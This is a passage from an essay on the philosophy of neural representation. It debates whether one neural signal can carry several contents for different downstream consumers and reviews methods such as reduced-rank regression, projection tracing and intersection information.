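4. These factors exist in nature, but nothing in nature singles out one of them and excludes the others.
5. Researchers can single one out by focusing on it.
6. Therefore, researchers' interests help to determine what the state represents.

Hacohen and Vishne call the property in step 2 exclusivity and compare it to marriage. In most countries, if Alice is legally married to Bob, she is not legally married to Carl, whereas friendship has no such restriction. But Alice could be married to Bob under one country's law and to Carl under another's, and each marriage would be exclusive within its own country. They infer that if the two countries united and marriage remained exclusive, she would be married to neither man. They conclude that each marriage exists only relative to one country considered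 without the other.

The second comparison is the rabbit-duck, a drawing in which the same long shapes can be a rabbit's ears or a duck's beak. It shows only a rabbit to one viewer at one moment, and only a duck to another viewer or to the same viewer later. The viewer is one example of a factor that content can depend on. In the brain, the factor might be a neuron's effect on a particular target.

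Hacohen and Vishne give researchers a modest role, since researchers' interests only select among factors that already exist. But they extend this role to all neural representations, including those with a single content. They expect multiple contents to become the norm as neuroscientists study populations, and think neuroscience should have one notion of representation.

### Can one state have several contents?

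Neuroscientists use the word "represent" in very different ways, as the philosopher Luis Favela describes in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, a discussion recorded by Middlebrooks (2025). *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) separates a neural response's sensitivity to a feature from its specificity to that feature, its invariance to other features and its downstream effects. A response can be sensitive to several features at once, such as motion and colour.

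The argument works only if "represent" means the same thing in its first two steps. The evidence for step 1 is that prefrontal activity varies with motion along one direction and with colour along another, and that both features influenced the monkeys' choices to some extent. This shows sensitivity to the features and perhaps some use of them. The case for step 2 concerns representation in the philosophers' sense, in which a state can be correct or mistaken.

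Hacohen and Vishne defend exclusivity by considering errors. If a neuron represents red, its strong firing is a mistake whenever nothing red is present. A state that represents "red or leftward" is correct for a green display moving left, so it does not represent red. They accept that a state can have a disjunctive content, but hold that it then represents only the disjunction.

These points show that "red" and "red or leftward" are different contents, but not that one state cannot have two contents. A state could be mistaken as a representation of red and correct as a representation of leftward motion. If "represents X" means that X is the state's entire content, exclusivity is trivially true, because a state has only one entire content. But the prefrontal population could then have a single content with two parts, like the pin on the map, and a neuroscientist who mentions only motion would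 be reporting half of it. Such a content could be wrong about motion alone, just as "It is Tuesday and it is raining" is wrong only about the day on a rainy Monday.

The prefrontal population is therefore a weak example of multiplicity, even if we set aside the reply that different directions are different vehicles. R is a stronger example, because both mechanisms use the same signal and every attempt to give it a single content had serious problems. Suppose that R has two contents, one for each consumer.

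### Does anyone have to choose the consumer?

A passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30. Her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. An object has only one velocity relative to any given frame of reference. Neither frame is privileged, and both facts hold whether or not anyone thinks about them. Someone who says "she is moving at 1 metre per second" has chosen a frame, but the choice only determines which fact they are stating.

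Content can have the same structure if it is a relation between a state, a condition and a consumer, with the researcher not included. Exclusivity then requires only that a state represent at most one condition for each consumer. R can have two contents and still meet this requirement, because it has one for the freezing mechanism and the other for the pupil mechanism.

Hacohen and Vishne anticipate a reply like this. A defender of natural content might say that two functions arose from two selection processes, each of which defines exactly one function. They answer that this only moves the problem from the functions to the processes, because considering one process without the other is an implicit choice.

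This answer confuses two meanings of "relative to A alone". It can mean that B makes no difference to the result, or that somebody has excluded B from consideration. The passenger's velocity relative to the train is relative to the train alone in the first sense, even though the ground is still there. The example of the united countries does not support the answer either. The passenger has no single velocity relative to "the train and the ground", but her velocity relative to the train still does not depend on an observer. Uniting two countries also changes the law, whereas two mechanisms in one animal remain two mechanisms when a researcher considers them together.

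If every choice between natural factors introduced subjectivity, velocity would be subjective too, and the conclusion would not be specific to brains. The argument does count against one requirement in Hacohen and Vishne's definition of "original content", that content be intrinsic to the vehicle. But their definition also requires content to be independent of anyone's interests, and a relation can meet that requirement without being intrinsic. In Millikan's theory, content already depends on consumers and their history, so it was never intrinsic in the sense that the argument rules out.

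The comparison with velocity shows that relative facts can be objective, but not that facts about content are. A researcher's interests might still affect content through how a consumer's function is defined. Hacohen (2022), in *What are neural representations?*, bases neural content on functions in Cummins's sense instead of historical ones. These functions depend on which capacity we want to explain, so a researcher who asks about feeding may assign different functions from one who asks about vision. Even then, whether a part contributes to a given capacity is a matter of fact. On a historical theory, a mechanism's function depends on why it survived, which the choice of what to explain doesn't affect.

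### Is the content definite for each consumer?

A state might not have a unique content relative to a consumer, unlike a passenger's velocity relative to a frame. The philosopher Frances Egan raises a problem that would arise even with a single consumer. In her *precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she divides the work of computational neuroscience into a theory and an informal "gloss". The theory specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, how its structures compute it, and what those structures reliably correlate with in the animal's environment. The gloss contains the statements about what the structures represent.

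For example, a mechanism in early vision computes how quickly light intensity changes across an image. If we describe its output as representing an edge, we can sort its responses into accurate and mistaken ones. On Egan's view, a response is accurate or mistaken only relative to such a description. Likewise, she thinks a theorist might describe the frog's signal as representing "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain its survival, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the prey-catching mechanism works.

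Shea answers that causal facts can determine which correlate a cell represents. Suppose a rat sets off from location L, finds food and becomes more likely to take that route again. A cell that is active at L also correlates with a black dot on the floor there and with a particular arrangement of visible features. The route led to food because the rat started at L, and the dot had no such effect. Shea compares this to a weighing scale, which tips because of an object's mass, even if the object's volume correlates with its mass. By the same test, predators explain why freezing persisted and drops in light explain why the pupil response did, and neither causal fact depends on anyone's interests.

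Shea concedes that looking at causes may not settle whether the content is "fly" or "flying nutritious object". He also says that an early visual signal usually serves several purposes, which would favour a content such as "little black thing" over "fly". This resembles the shared-condition answer for R, so his theory may not give each consumer its own content. Still, his test narrows the candidates without depending on anyone's aims, and it leaves a much smaller range than the one in Egan's frog example.

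Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, criticise Egan for treating vehicles as real while leaving content out of the theory. They argue that experimenters find a vehicle by looking for activity that correlates with a stimulus or behaviour, provisionally taking it to represent that variable, and then revising their ideas about both the vehicle and its content. They might move from firing rates to spike timing, or from single cells to populations. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan says that the correlated variable is an objective determinant of content, not content itself. A guess about content can help experimenters discover a structure even if content is not an essential property of that structure.

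Egan's argument is stronger where the wiring is known. In the X/Y code, the targets' weights pick out the sum and the difference before anyone decides what these represent. Experimenters who record from a brain usually have to search for directions, much as Mace and Roskies describe. But the fact that researchers discover vehicles this way does not show that the vehicles depend on the search.

In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Karen Neander doubts that, dualism aside, there is a stable position between accepting natural content and rejecting content altogether. Egan says that she and realists disagree about whether objective variables fully determine content or the theorist's goals also play a part. In the cloud case, her theory could include the facts that freezing left the animal less time to feed and that wider pupils helped it see. A consumer-based theorist would say that these facts,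 with the mechanisms' histories, already make R false for one mechanism and true for the other. Egan would say that "false" and "true" are useful descriptions of the same facts, so further recordings from the animal would not settle the disagreement.

Cao takes a pragmatic approach to representation in her workshop slides, *What are representations for?* (2022), asking what we want the notion for in a given context. We might use it to connect facts about wiring with facts about behaviour, or to abbreviate a complicated description of physical states. She distinguishes four senses of the term: thoughts and experiences, patterns of activity that vary with something of interest, states that carry information for a user, and schemes that map a class of contents onto physical configurations. A prefrontal population could represent both motion and colour in the second sense without any downstream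 target using either.

### What counts as evidence

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's two conditions for content to be explanatory. Scientists must distinguish states partly by their content, and a natural relation must determine that content. Heemskerk argues that Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques meets both. Chang and Tsao described each face f by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture and hue. Each cell had its own list of 50 weights, a, and its response depended on the sum a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₅₀f₅₀. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Both kinds compute the same type of function, so Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguish them by what they represent.

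Egan can accept the distinction but deny the conclusion. Her theory includes correlations with external features, so she can say that some cells respond to shape and others to appearance. The example shows that the explanation must refer to those features, but not that it must treat the cells as correct or mistaken about them.

Heemskerk's account of what determines content is more useful here. A state can represent only what earlier parts of the system can discriminate and later parts can decode. If a neuron fires at 50 spikes per second for green and 100 for blue, but every downstream cell treats any rate above 50 as 50, only an experimenter can use the difference. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from the responses of about 200 cells and proposed that the brain uses a similar linear readout. Heemskerk says this proposal needs further testing. Such a test would examine what the brain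 can do, regardless of what the experimenters hoped to explain.

Rathkopf makes a similar point about quantities of information, which can seem subjective because they depend on what the receiver already knows. If a politician picks one of four prepared speeches at random, the speechwriter gains log₂ 4 = 2 bits by recognising which one it is, while most of the audience gains much more. For nervous systems, Rathkopf replaces the person with a mechanism whose function is to exploit a correlation. Experimenters who estimate that the blowfly's H1 neuron transmits 81 bits per second choose which stimuli to show the fly, but they can choose badly, because the fly uses H1's signals to steer through a particular kind of visual motion.

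Rathkopf concedes that there may be no final estimate when a neuron has several roles that experimenters cannot easily separate. If they can separate the roles, as in the example of the two motor neurons, each receiver can have its own estimate. These separate estimates are a good model for relative content, although they do not measure meaning.

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond thinks philosophers can explain how representational explanations work without defining representation. He compares the brain to the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculation. Researchers understand its gears by treating them as representing the sun and moon, so they can use relations between those bodies to model the gears. Similarly, neuroscientists use relations in the environment to model the brain. Cells in the hippocampus correlate with an animal's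 location and also with the direction it intends to turn. The second correlation arises because animals move to one side before turning, and Richmond takes this as a reason to model the cells in terms of location.

Richmond calls his view realist because these models can be true of real causal structures. But on his view, which responses count as misrepresentations depends on what researchers need to model. If a brain area responds to a perfect fake face, researchers may call the response correct or incorrect, depending on which causal processes they want to capture. Richmond is therefore closer to Egan than to Shea on whether R is mistaken about the cloud.

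The table applies these positions to R. The entries for Rathkopf and Heemskerk treat each mechanism as a separate receiver, which goes slightly beyond their own examples.

| Position | Evidence that bears on R | What researchers' aims decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hacohen and Vishne | The functions and effects of each mechanism | Which factor to consider, and so which content R has |
| Egan | What R correlates with and what it causes | Which content to assign, and so what counts as an error |
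| Cao | Whether R does the job for which we need the notion | What that job is |
| Shea | Which conditions caused each response to last | Nothing about the content itself |
| Rathkopf | Lesions, anatomy and behaviour that show which differences each mechanism exploits | Which receiver to study |
| Heemskerk | What the visual system can discriminate and each mechanism can decode | Which capacity to study |
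| Richmond | Which environmental model best predicts and explains the animal's responses | Which responses to model and which to set aside as errors |

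## Do different brain areas read different signals from the same neurons?

The X target and the Y target are invented cells with known weights. In a real brain, experimenters seldom know the weights with which one area reads another, so they look for indirect evidence by recording many neurons in two areas at once and testing which patterns of activity in one area predict activity in the other. If two areas read different signals from a third, different patterns in the third area should predict activity in each.

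### Reduced-rank regression

The usual method is reduced-rank regression, which looks for a few directions in the source area's activity that predict activity in the target area. Suppose that three cells in a target area fire at n₁ + n₂, 2(n₁ + n₂) and 3(n₁ + n₂). Separate regressions would give each cell its own pair of weights, but all three pairs lie along the direction (1, 1), so the sum n₁ + n₂ alone predicts all three cells. Like the X target, these cells would not respond to a change from (4, 2) to (5, 1), because the sum stays at 6. Neuroscientists call such changes private to the source area.

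Real recordings are noisier, and Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced rank regression for neural communication*, set out a procedure with three steps:

1. For each target neuron, find the weighted sum of source neurons that best predicts its firing.
2. Use these sums to predict the target area's activity throughout the recording, and find the r patterns that account for most of the variation in the predictions.
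3. Keep only the part of the weights that produces those r patterns.

If x lists the firing rates of the source neurons, the prediction for the target neurons is V(Uᵀx). Uᵀx is a list of r numbers, one for each source direction, and V turns those numbers into a prediction for every target neuron. Researchers try several values of r and test each on held-out data. If a model with a small r predicts the target activity as well as the full regression does, they say that the areas interact through a communication subspace, which consists of the source directions in U.

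These directions depend on how activity in the source area varied as well as on the weights. Suppose one direction has twice the weight of another, but activity has nine times the variance along the other. Each direction contributes its variance times its squared weight, so the heavily weighted direction contributes 4 and the lightly weighted one contributes 9. With r = 1, the method keeps the lightly weighted direction. It therefore finds signals that correlated with the target's activity during the recording, and these need not match the synaptic connections. Perhaps for this reason, *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* replaces "communication subspaces" with the more neutral "additive interaction subspaces".

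### Two areas of the visual cortex

The best-known use of the method is a 2019 study in *Neuron* by João Semedo and colleagues. They studied V1, the first cortical area to process most visual signals, and V2, which receives many of V1's axons. The figures here come from the fuller account in Semedo's doctoral thesis, *Inter-area communication in the brain* (Semedo, 2018).

Electrodes recorded activity in V1 and V2 while anaesthetised macaques were shown drifting striped patterns. A shared stimulus would make the two areas vary together even if neither affected the other, so Semedo analysed how responses to the same stimulus fluctuated from trial to trial. He split the V1 neurons into a source group and a target group, and matched the target group to the V2 neurons in size and firing rates. He could then use the source group to predict activity in both the V1 target group and the V2 neurons.

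| Average across recordings | Predicting other V1 neurons | Predicting V2 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target's variability predicted | 12.9% | 15.2% |
| Dimensions of the target's own activity | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Source dimensions needed for the prediction | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The source neurons predicted activity in V2 and in the V1 target group about equally well, but V2 followed fewer dimensions of their activity. V2's own activity had more dimensions than the V1 target group's, so simpler activity in V2 does not explain the difference. Removing the three best-predicted V2 neurons from each data set left the average number of dimensions V2 followed at 2.2, so a few well-predicted neurons do not explain it either.

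The exact number of dimensions is less informative than the comparison between the two targets. With 100 trials instead of 400, Semedo could find only about one dimension for either target. Wu and Pillow reanalysed one session and got the best predictions with four dimensions, or with seven after adding a penalty on large weights. Their numbers differ from Semedo's partly because they looked for the best performance, whereas Semedo looked for the fewest dimensions that did about as well as the full regression. The predictions leave most of V2's variability unexplained. Semedo's simulations suggest that this could be due to random spiking in V2, or to recording only a fraction of the V1 neurons that project there. In the second case, V2 activity may also depend on other dimensions that the recordings missed.

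V2 probably does not apply one fixed weighted sum, either. The directions Semedo found for one orientation of the stripes performed about 75% as well on stripes at right angles as directions fitted to that second orientation. Performance did not drop this way in simulated data with a fixed linear mapping. A weighted sum therefore only approximates what V2 computes, though the weights change gradually from one orientation to the next.

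The directions matter more than their number in judging whether readouts differ. The V1 directions that best predicted V2 were not aligned with those that best predicted other V1 neurons, or with V1's largest fluctuations. The same source neurons were thus related differently to two sets of possible targets. This is weaker than evidence from two downstream areas, since neurons within V1 may vary together because they share inputs, not because one group reads the other.

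The Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019) reports that no specific subset of V1 neurons drives V2, so the separation does not seem to come from a division of labour among them. In an article for Carnegie Mellon University, Durham suggests that such a separation could let one area send colour to one target and motion to another. The V1–V2 experiment did not test this, since its stimuli differed only in orientation.

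If later experiments confirm the suggestion, the colour area and the motion area read different directions, as the X target and the Y target do. That would support different readouts but not relative content, which would require the two areas to read the same direction for different purposes. Regression can show how similar two areas' directions are, but not what either area uses its signal for.

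### Signals in both directions

V2 also sends axons back to V1, so the two areas influence each other. In *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas use different population activity*, Semedo, Jasper and colleagues (2022) separated the two influences by their timing. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pair of directions, one in each area, along which activity is most strongly correlated. They then shifted one area's recording in time to see which area's activity led.

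Shortly after the stripes appeared, V1 activity was most closely related to V2 activity about 3 milliseconds later, which suggests that signals were mainly going from V1 to V2. Once the screen went blank, V2 tended to lead, and the directions that linked activity in the two areas changed. During the blank period, directions fitted to the early period captured only 36% as much correlation as directions fitted to the blank period. The team found a similar change between V1 and another visual area, V4, in awake monkeys. The same neurons took part in both kinds of interaction, and the team found none that specialised in one.

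Semedo and colleagues propose that separate directions allow V2 to influence V1 without directly altering what V1 sends forward. If so, the same V1 neurons carry two signals, producing one for V2 along some directions and consuming one from V2 along others. V1 and V2 swap roles between the two signals, so this does not give a single V1 signal two consumers. The analysis also compares periods when one influence was stronger, though both may be present at any moment. Byron Yu, a member of the team, described a method for separating simultaneous signals in a 2023 talk listed under World Wide's *communication subspace*.

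### Where the axons go

Two areas can also receive different signals because different neurons project to them. If no neuron projects to both areas, they share no vehicle, and the directions they read are exactly perpendicular because a missing synapse counts as a weight of zero.

Experimenters can check this by injecting a tracer into a target area. Axons there take it up and carry it back to their cell bodies, marking the neurons that project to that area. The groups of Christopher Harvey and Stefano Panzeri combined this labelling with imaging in *Specialized structure of neural population codes in parietal cortex outputs* (Safaai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Mice had to match a remembered cue to a later one. The team compared neurons in the posterior parietal cortex that projected to different areas. Each group of neurons carried information about the cues, the mouse's choice and its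 movement, but those projecting to the anterior cingulate cortex, an area in the frontal midline, carried more information about the cues.

Neurons with the same target also had more strongly correlated activity. Some of these correlations reduced the group's information and others increased it, but their overall arrangement was beneficial. Safaai and colleagues did not find this arrangement in the surrounding neurons, whose targets were unknown, or on trials when the mice chose wrongly. This suggests that neurons sharing a target matter as a group, which fits the idea that a target uses the pattern of activity across the group rather than the firing of one cell. But the outputs differed only by degree in the information they carried, so two areas may receive much the same information from different cells.

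The division is sharper in the part of the mouse's touch cortex that serves the whiskers. Chen, Carta and colleagues (2013), in *Behaviour-dependent recruitment of long-range projection neurons in somatosensory cortex*, compared neurons projecting to the secondary touch area with neurons projecting to the motor cortex and found that the two groups hardly overlapped. On trials with the same decision, activity in the first group better distinguished textures, and activity in the second better distinguished an object's location. So these two areas receive different signals mostly because different neurons project to them.

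Elsewhere, branching is common. Han, Kebschull and colleagues (2018), in *The logic of single-cell projections from visual cortex*, mapped the projections of 591 neurons in mouse V1 and found that most reached several cortical areas, often in non-random combinations. A tracer in one target does not reveal a neuron's other branches, so a cell labelled as projecting to the anterior cingulate cortex may send the same spikes to other areas too.

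Two areas sharing some neurons is not enough for readout-relative content, since each area may combine those neurons with others. The most promising test case would be a group of neurons that all branch to the same two areas, with similar connection weights in both. Researchers can identify such a group by tracing where the neurons project, but tracing doesn't measure the weights.

### A summary for the analyst or a signal for the brain?

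Even if a few directions predict a target's activity well, they might only be a convenient description. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, distinguishes two views. On the weak principle, reducing thousands of neurons to a few dimensions is a useful tool for making sense of data. On the strong principle, those dimensions are the signal the circuit itself uses, and the tuning of single neurons is a by-product of how much each contributes to them.

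Consumer-based theories need something close to the strong principle wherever they assign content to a direction, because a direction has no consumer unless some target responds to activity along it as such. They do not need the whole principle, though, since a target could respond to one direction in a population whose activity has thousands of dimensions.

Humphries warns that the number of dimensions depends on the analyst's choices. Longer time steps usually produce fewer dimensions, because neurons that do not fire together within a few milliseconds may still do so within a second. Most anaesthetics also make neurons fluctuate together, which can make activity look simpler than it is. Both concerns apply to the V1–V2 recordings, but the main comparison holds up fairly well. Semedo found that fewer dimensions of V1 activity were needed to predict V2 activity than to predict the activity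 of other V1 neurons, with time steps from 20 milliseconds to a second, and also found low-dimensional interactions between V1 and V4 in alert monkeys.

Some of the evidence Humphries cites for the strong principle concerns downstream use more directly. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, a few dimensions of activity in the crawling circuit are enough to decode the commands to the neck muscles, and adding more dimensions does not improve the decoding. This shows that the few dimensions contain what the muscles need, but an experimenter still does the decoding.

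In another experiment, monkeys moved a cursor with the activity of about 90 recorded units in the motor cortex. This activity varied along roughly 10 dimensions. The experimenters then changed how the activity controlled the cursor. The monkeys adapted more easily when the new rule used the existing dimensions than when it required activity outside them. The readout's weights are known here because the experimenters chose them. The result shows which patterns the motor cortex can readily produce, but not which of them its natural targets read.

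### Changing the signal

Only an intervention can show that a target responds to a direction. Humphries's best example comes from the leech, in which some neurons take part in both swimming and crawling. Briggman and colleagues found individual cells whose activity differed strongly between the two, but exciting or inhibiting those cells did not affect which behaviour occurred. They then chose the cell that contributed most to separating the two behaviours in a low-dimensional description of the neurons' activity. Inhibiting it made swimming more likely, and exciting it made crawling more likely.

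The strongly tuned cells did not control the behaviour, although they were the obvious candidates for representing it. But driving one cell moves population activity along that cell's axis, which may change several signals at once. Humphries adds that an intervention can affect behaviour indirectly, by disturbing other regions the behaviour depends on.

Javadzadeh (2022) briefly silenced either V1 or the higher visual area LM in mice while recording from the other (*Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*). Each area influenced the other, but which neurons it affected changed within a tenth of a second. LM's influence on V1 changed even faster when the visual stimulus predicted a reward. These influences are causal, but silencing an area removes all its signals together, so the experiment cannot show which direction in that area's activity was responsible.

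A direct test of different readouts would shift the activity of shared neurons along the direction that predicts activity in one target but not the other, record both targets, and then repeat this with the other target's direction. If each target responded only to its own direction, the two would be reading different signals from the same neurons. None of these studies ran this test. A test of relative content would shift activity along a direction that both targets follow, and would also have to establish what each target's response is for. In the cloud case, for example, if R were artificially triggered with no hawk nearby, both responses would fail to serve their purposes on a bright day, but only the freezing would fail as the light faded.

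## How can one measure which encoded information guides behaviour?

Activity in one area can predict activity in another even if the second area does nothing useful with what it receives. An animal's behaviour offers a way to check. A monkey that reliably reports the direction of motion must be getting information about motion from somewhere, but it is difficult to find out whether that information comes from the recorded neurons.

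Three things vary from trial to trial in such an experiment: the stimulus S, the recorded response R and the animal's choice C. Mutual information measures how closely any two of them go together. For the stimulus and the response it is

I(S:R) = Σ p(s,r) log₂ [p(s,r) / (p(s)p(r))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of stimulus and response. It is zero if the two are independent. If there are two equally common stimuli and the response always reveals which one occurred, it is 1 bit. I(S:R) is the stimulus information in the response, and I(R:C) is its choice information.

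### Information that the animal does not use

Even when neurons carry information about both the stimulus and the choice, the stimulus information may not guide behaviour. Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*. Suppose two neurons both fire their first spike earlier for a green light than for a blue one. The sum of the two spike times then separates the colours. But if the circuit that makes the choice has no record of when the light came on, it can only compare the neurons with each other. The choice then depends on the difference between the spike times, which varies at random and is unrelated to colour. The information about colour and the information about choice therefore lie along perpendicular directions, like the sum and the difference in the X/Y code.

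An animal that relied on these spike times alone would be guessing. It can still do the task if another feature, such as the number of spikes, also affects its choice. Average performance is then misleading. When the experimenter makes the colours harder to tell apart, the animal and a decoder that uses the spike times both get worse, so their performance curves can match. Single trials show the difference, because the animal is no more likely to make a mistake when the sum of the spike times happens to indicate the wrong colour.

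*Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* reports that in MT, a visual area that responds to motion, the largest choice-related activity lay along a different direction in population activity from the one along which motion drove the neurons. A neuron's weight along one direction hardly predicted its weight along the other (correlation 0.146).

Panzeri and colleagues propose that "the neural code" should mean only the features of neural activity that carry sensory information the animal uses. Their simplest measure decodes the stimulus from this activity on each trial and counts how often the decoder and the animal are both right. Suppose that in 100 trials the decoder is right 80 times and the animal 75 times. Both would be right about 60 times if their successes were unrelated, so if both are right 70 times, the animal tends to do well when the neurons' activity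 is accurate. The animal's success rate on the trials the decoder got right, 70 out of 80 or 87.5%, indicates how efficiently it uses the information.

### Intersection information

The result of this count depends on the decoder, which may work quite differently from the brain, and it keeps only the decoder's best guess. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, avoid both problems with partial information decomposition. This method takes the information that S and R together carry about C and divides it into four parts:

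- shared information, SI(C:{S;R}), which either S or R provides alone
- information that only S provides, such as a stimulus feature that affects the choice through other neurons
- information that only R provides, such as a habit of looking right
- complementary information, which is available only from S and R together.

Pica and colleagues use one of several definitions of shared information, by Nils Bertschinger and others. It considers every joint distribution q that keeps the observed relations between S and C and between R and C. The shared information, SI(C:{S;R}), is the largest value of I_q(S:R) − I_q(S:R|C) across these distributions, where I_q(S:R|C) is the information between S and R once C is known. The other parts follow by subtraction. For example, the part that only R provides is I(R:C) − SI(C:{S;R}).

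Shared information about the choice is a flawed measure because it can be positive for neurons that carry no information about the stimulus. Suppose a monkey looks right only if the dots are moving right and it is paying attention. Each condition holds on half of the trials, independently of the other. A neuron that follows only attention has no stimulus information. But motion and attention each carry 0.31 bits about the choice. Because both have the same statistical relation to the choice, all 0.31 bits count as shared under the definition.

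Pica and colleagues therefore also calculate the information about the stimulus that the response and the choice share, and take the smaller value:

I_II(S;R;C) = min{SI(C:{S;R}), SI(S:{R;C})}

They call this intersection information. Two sources cannot share more information about a target than either of them carries about it. The first term is therefore no larger than I(S:C) or I(R:C), and the second is no larger than I(S:R) or I(S:C). The minimum of the two terms cannot exceed any of these three quantities. For the attention neuron, I(S:R) is zero, so the intersection information is also zero.

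One can calculate the measure by hand for simple cases. Suppose that red and green are equally common, rightward and leftward motion are too, and colour and motion are independent. The stimulus then contains 2 bits, and R carries both bits if it copies both features. If the choice follows motion, I(S:C) is 1 bit. Both shared terms equal I(S:C), because once R is known, neither S nor C adds anything about the other. Half of the encoded information therefore guides the choice. The table compares this case with three other invented ones, in bits.

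| What R carries | What determines the choice | I(S:R) | I(R:C) | I(S:C) | Intersection information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and motion | Motion | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour | Motion | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention | Motion and attention together | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Colour and a random bias to one side | Motion on half the trials, the bias on the rest | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

In the last case, R carries information about both the stimulus and the choice, and the stimulus also predicts the choice. But the monkey uses none of R's information about the stimulus, because R affects its choice only through the bias.

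A monkey that followed colour would also produce the 1 bit in the first row, so one cannot tell from that figure which feature the monkey used. To find out, one can treat each feature as the stimulus in turn, which gives 1 bit for motion and none for colour. But this works only if the features vary independently. If red dots moved right and green dots left on 90% of trials, colour would have 0.53 bits of intersection information even though the monkey ignored it.

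### How much of the information is used?

Pica and colleagues applied the measure to recordings from two earlier experiments. In one, rats felt a surface with their whiskers and reported its texture, with an average accuracy of 76.9%, and the recordings covered 299 cells in the primary somatosensory cortex, the first cortical area to process touch. The team separated each cell's spike rate from its spike timing by weighting every spike equally to calculate rate and weighting each spike by when it occurred to calculate timing. The timing weights averaged zero, so the number of spikes didn't contribute to the timing value.

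In the other experiment, mice heard a sound on the left or right and reported which side by turning in a virtual maze. The team compared the firing rates of 329 cells in the auditory cortex with those of 384 cells in the posterior parietal cortex, which links the senses to movement. The table gives averages per cell, in thousandths of a bit.

| Activity | Stimulus information | Choice information | Intersection information | Share of stimulus information used |
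|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat touch cortex, spike timing | 9 ± 2 | 16 ± 1 | 7 ± 1 | about 80% |
| Rat touch cortex, spike rate | 8.5 ± 1.1 | 3.0 ± 0.7 | 3.0 ± 0.6 | about 30% |
| Mouse auditory cortex | 10 ± 3 | 2.8 ± 1.4 | 2.3 ± 0.8 | 24 ± 11% |
| Mouse parietal cortex | 5 ± 1 | 6.4 ± 1.2 | 3.6 ± 0.8 | 73 ± 24% |

Spike timing and firing rate carried about the same amount of information about texture, but the rats' choices reflected much more of the information in timing. Timing carried 0.016 bits of information about the choice, of which at most 0.007 bits concerned texture. The rest may reflect factors such as attention or a preference for one side.

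The comparison between the two mouse areas is less secure. Intersection information differed by only 0.0013 bits, barely more than the uncertainty in that difference if the errors are standard errors. This is hard to reconcile with Pica and colleagues' p-value of less than one in a million. The share of information used differs more clearly between the areas, though the errors are large.

All of these amounts are small. In a balanced two-way task, an accuracy of 76.9% corresponds to about 0.22 bits of information between stimulus and choice, while a typical rat cell's timing has only 0.007 bits of intersection information. This fits the earlier point that it is hard to credit an animal's success to a single neuron.

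The share of information used is not a fixed property of a brain area either. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025) found in *MINT*, a paper describing a software toolbox for such analyses, that mice used about 90% of the stimulus information in single auditory cortex cells when telling tones apart. That is far above the 24% in the earlier experiment, but the task was different and Lorenz and colleagues analysed groups of cells chosen for carrying task-relevant information.

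As a decoder combined more cells, up to 20, stimulus information grew faster than intersection information. The estimated number of cells needed to account for the mice's performance was about 23 based on stimulus information and about 34 based on intersection information. Both estimates come from extending fitted curves beyond the 20 recorded cells. For most pairs of cells, the direction that best separated the tones differed slightly from the one that best separated the choices, which would explain why the mice didn't use all the stimulus information.

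### Changes in use

The share of encoded information that guides behaviour can change with learning. Panniello, Gillon and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex*, trained eight mice to feel a pole with their whiskers and lick for water only when it was in one of two positions. Early in training, when the mice were right at most 55% of the time, touch neurons already carried information about the pole's position but almost none about the choice. Once accuracy exceeded 75%, the neurons carried more information about position. In cells with significant intersection information, it made up more than three quarters of the information about position.

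Some of this increase could have occurred simply because a mouse that performs better makes choices that match the stimulus more closely. To rule this out, the team selected trials so that accuracy was 75% at every stage, and intersection information still rose. On a consumer-based theory, this kind of learning could give a downstream circuit the new function of responding to the pole's position, but the recordings do not identify that circuit.

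The way people use encoded information can also change within seconds. In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) showed people a sequence of twelve discs at different angles and asked them to estimate the average position the discs came from. Halfway through, participants judged whether this position was to the left or right of a line. For at least the next two discs, those that contradicted this judgement influenced the final estimate less than those that agreed with it.

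Magnetic recordings of brain activity from 29 participants showed no significant difference in how well visual areas of the parietal cortex encoded the two kinds of disc, but intersection information was lower for the contradictory ones. The evidence for equal encoding was weak, but stronger in a control condition where participants received a cue instead of making the judgement. In both conditions, the brain seems to have encoded the contradictory evidence but made less use of it.

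### Inferring weights from choices

Intersection information measures how much information an animal uses, but not which weights its brain applies. Another group of methods tries to recover the weights from the relation between each neuron's noise and the animal's choices. Suppose the stimulus stays the same and a readout computes y = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ. The covariance between neuron k and the readout is then

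dₖ = Vₖ₁w₁ + Vₖ₂w₂ + … + Vₖₙwₙ

where Vₖⱼ is the covariance between the noise in neurons k and j. In matrix form, d = Vw. When the animal makes a yes/no choice by comparing y with a threshold, the covariances with the choice are proportional to these.

A neuron can therefore predict the choice even if its readout weight is zero. Take two neurons whose noise has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and a readout with weights of 1 and 0. Their covariances with the readout are 1 and 0.5, so the second neuron predicts the choice only because its noise is correlated with the first neuron's. An experimenter who records both neurons can solve w = V⁻¹d for the correct weights. An experimenter who records only the second would estimate its weight as 0.5 instead of 0.

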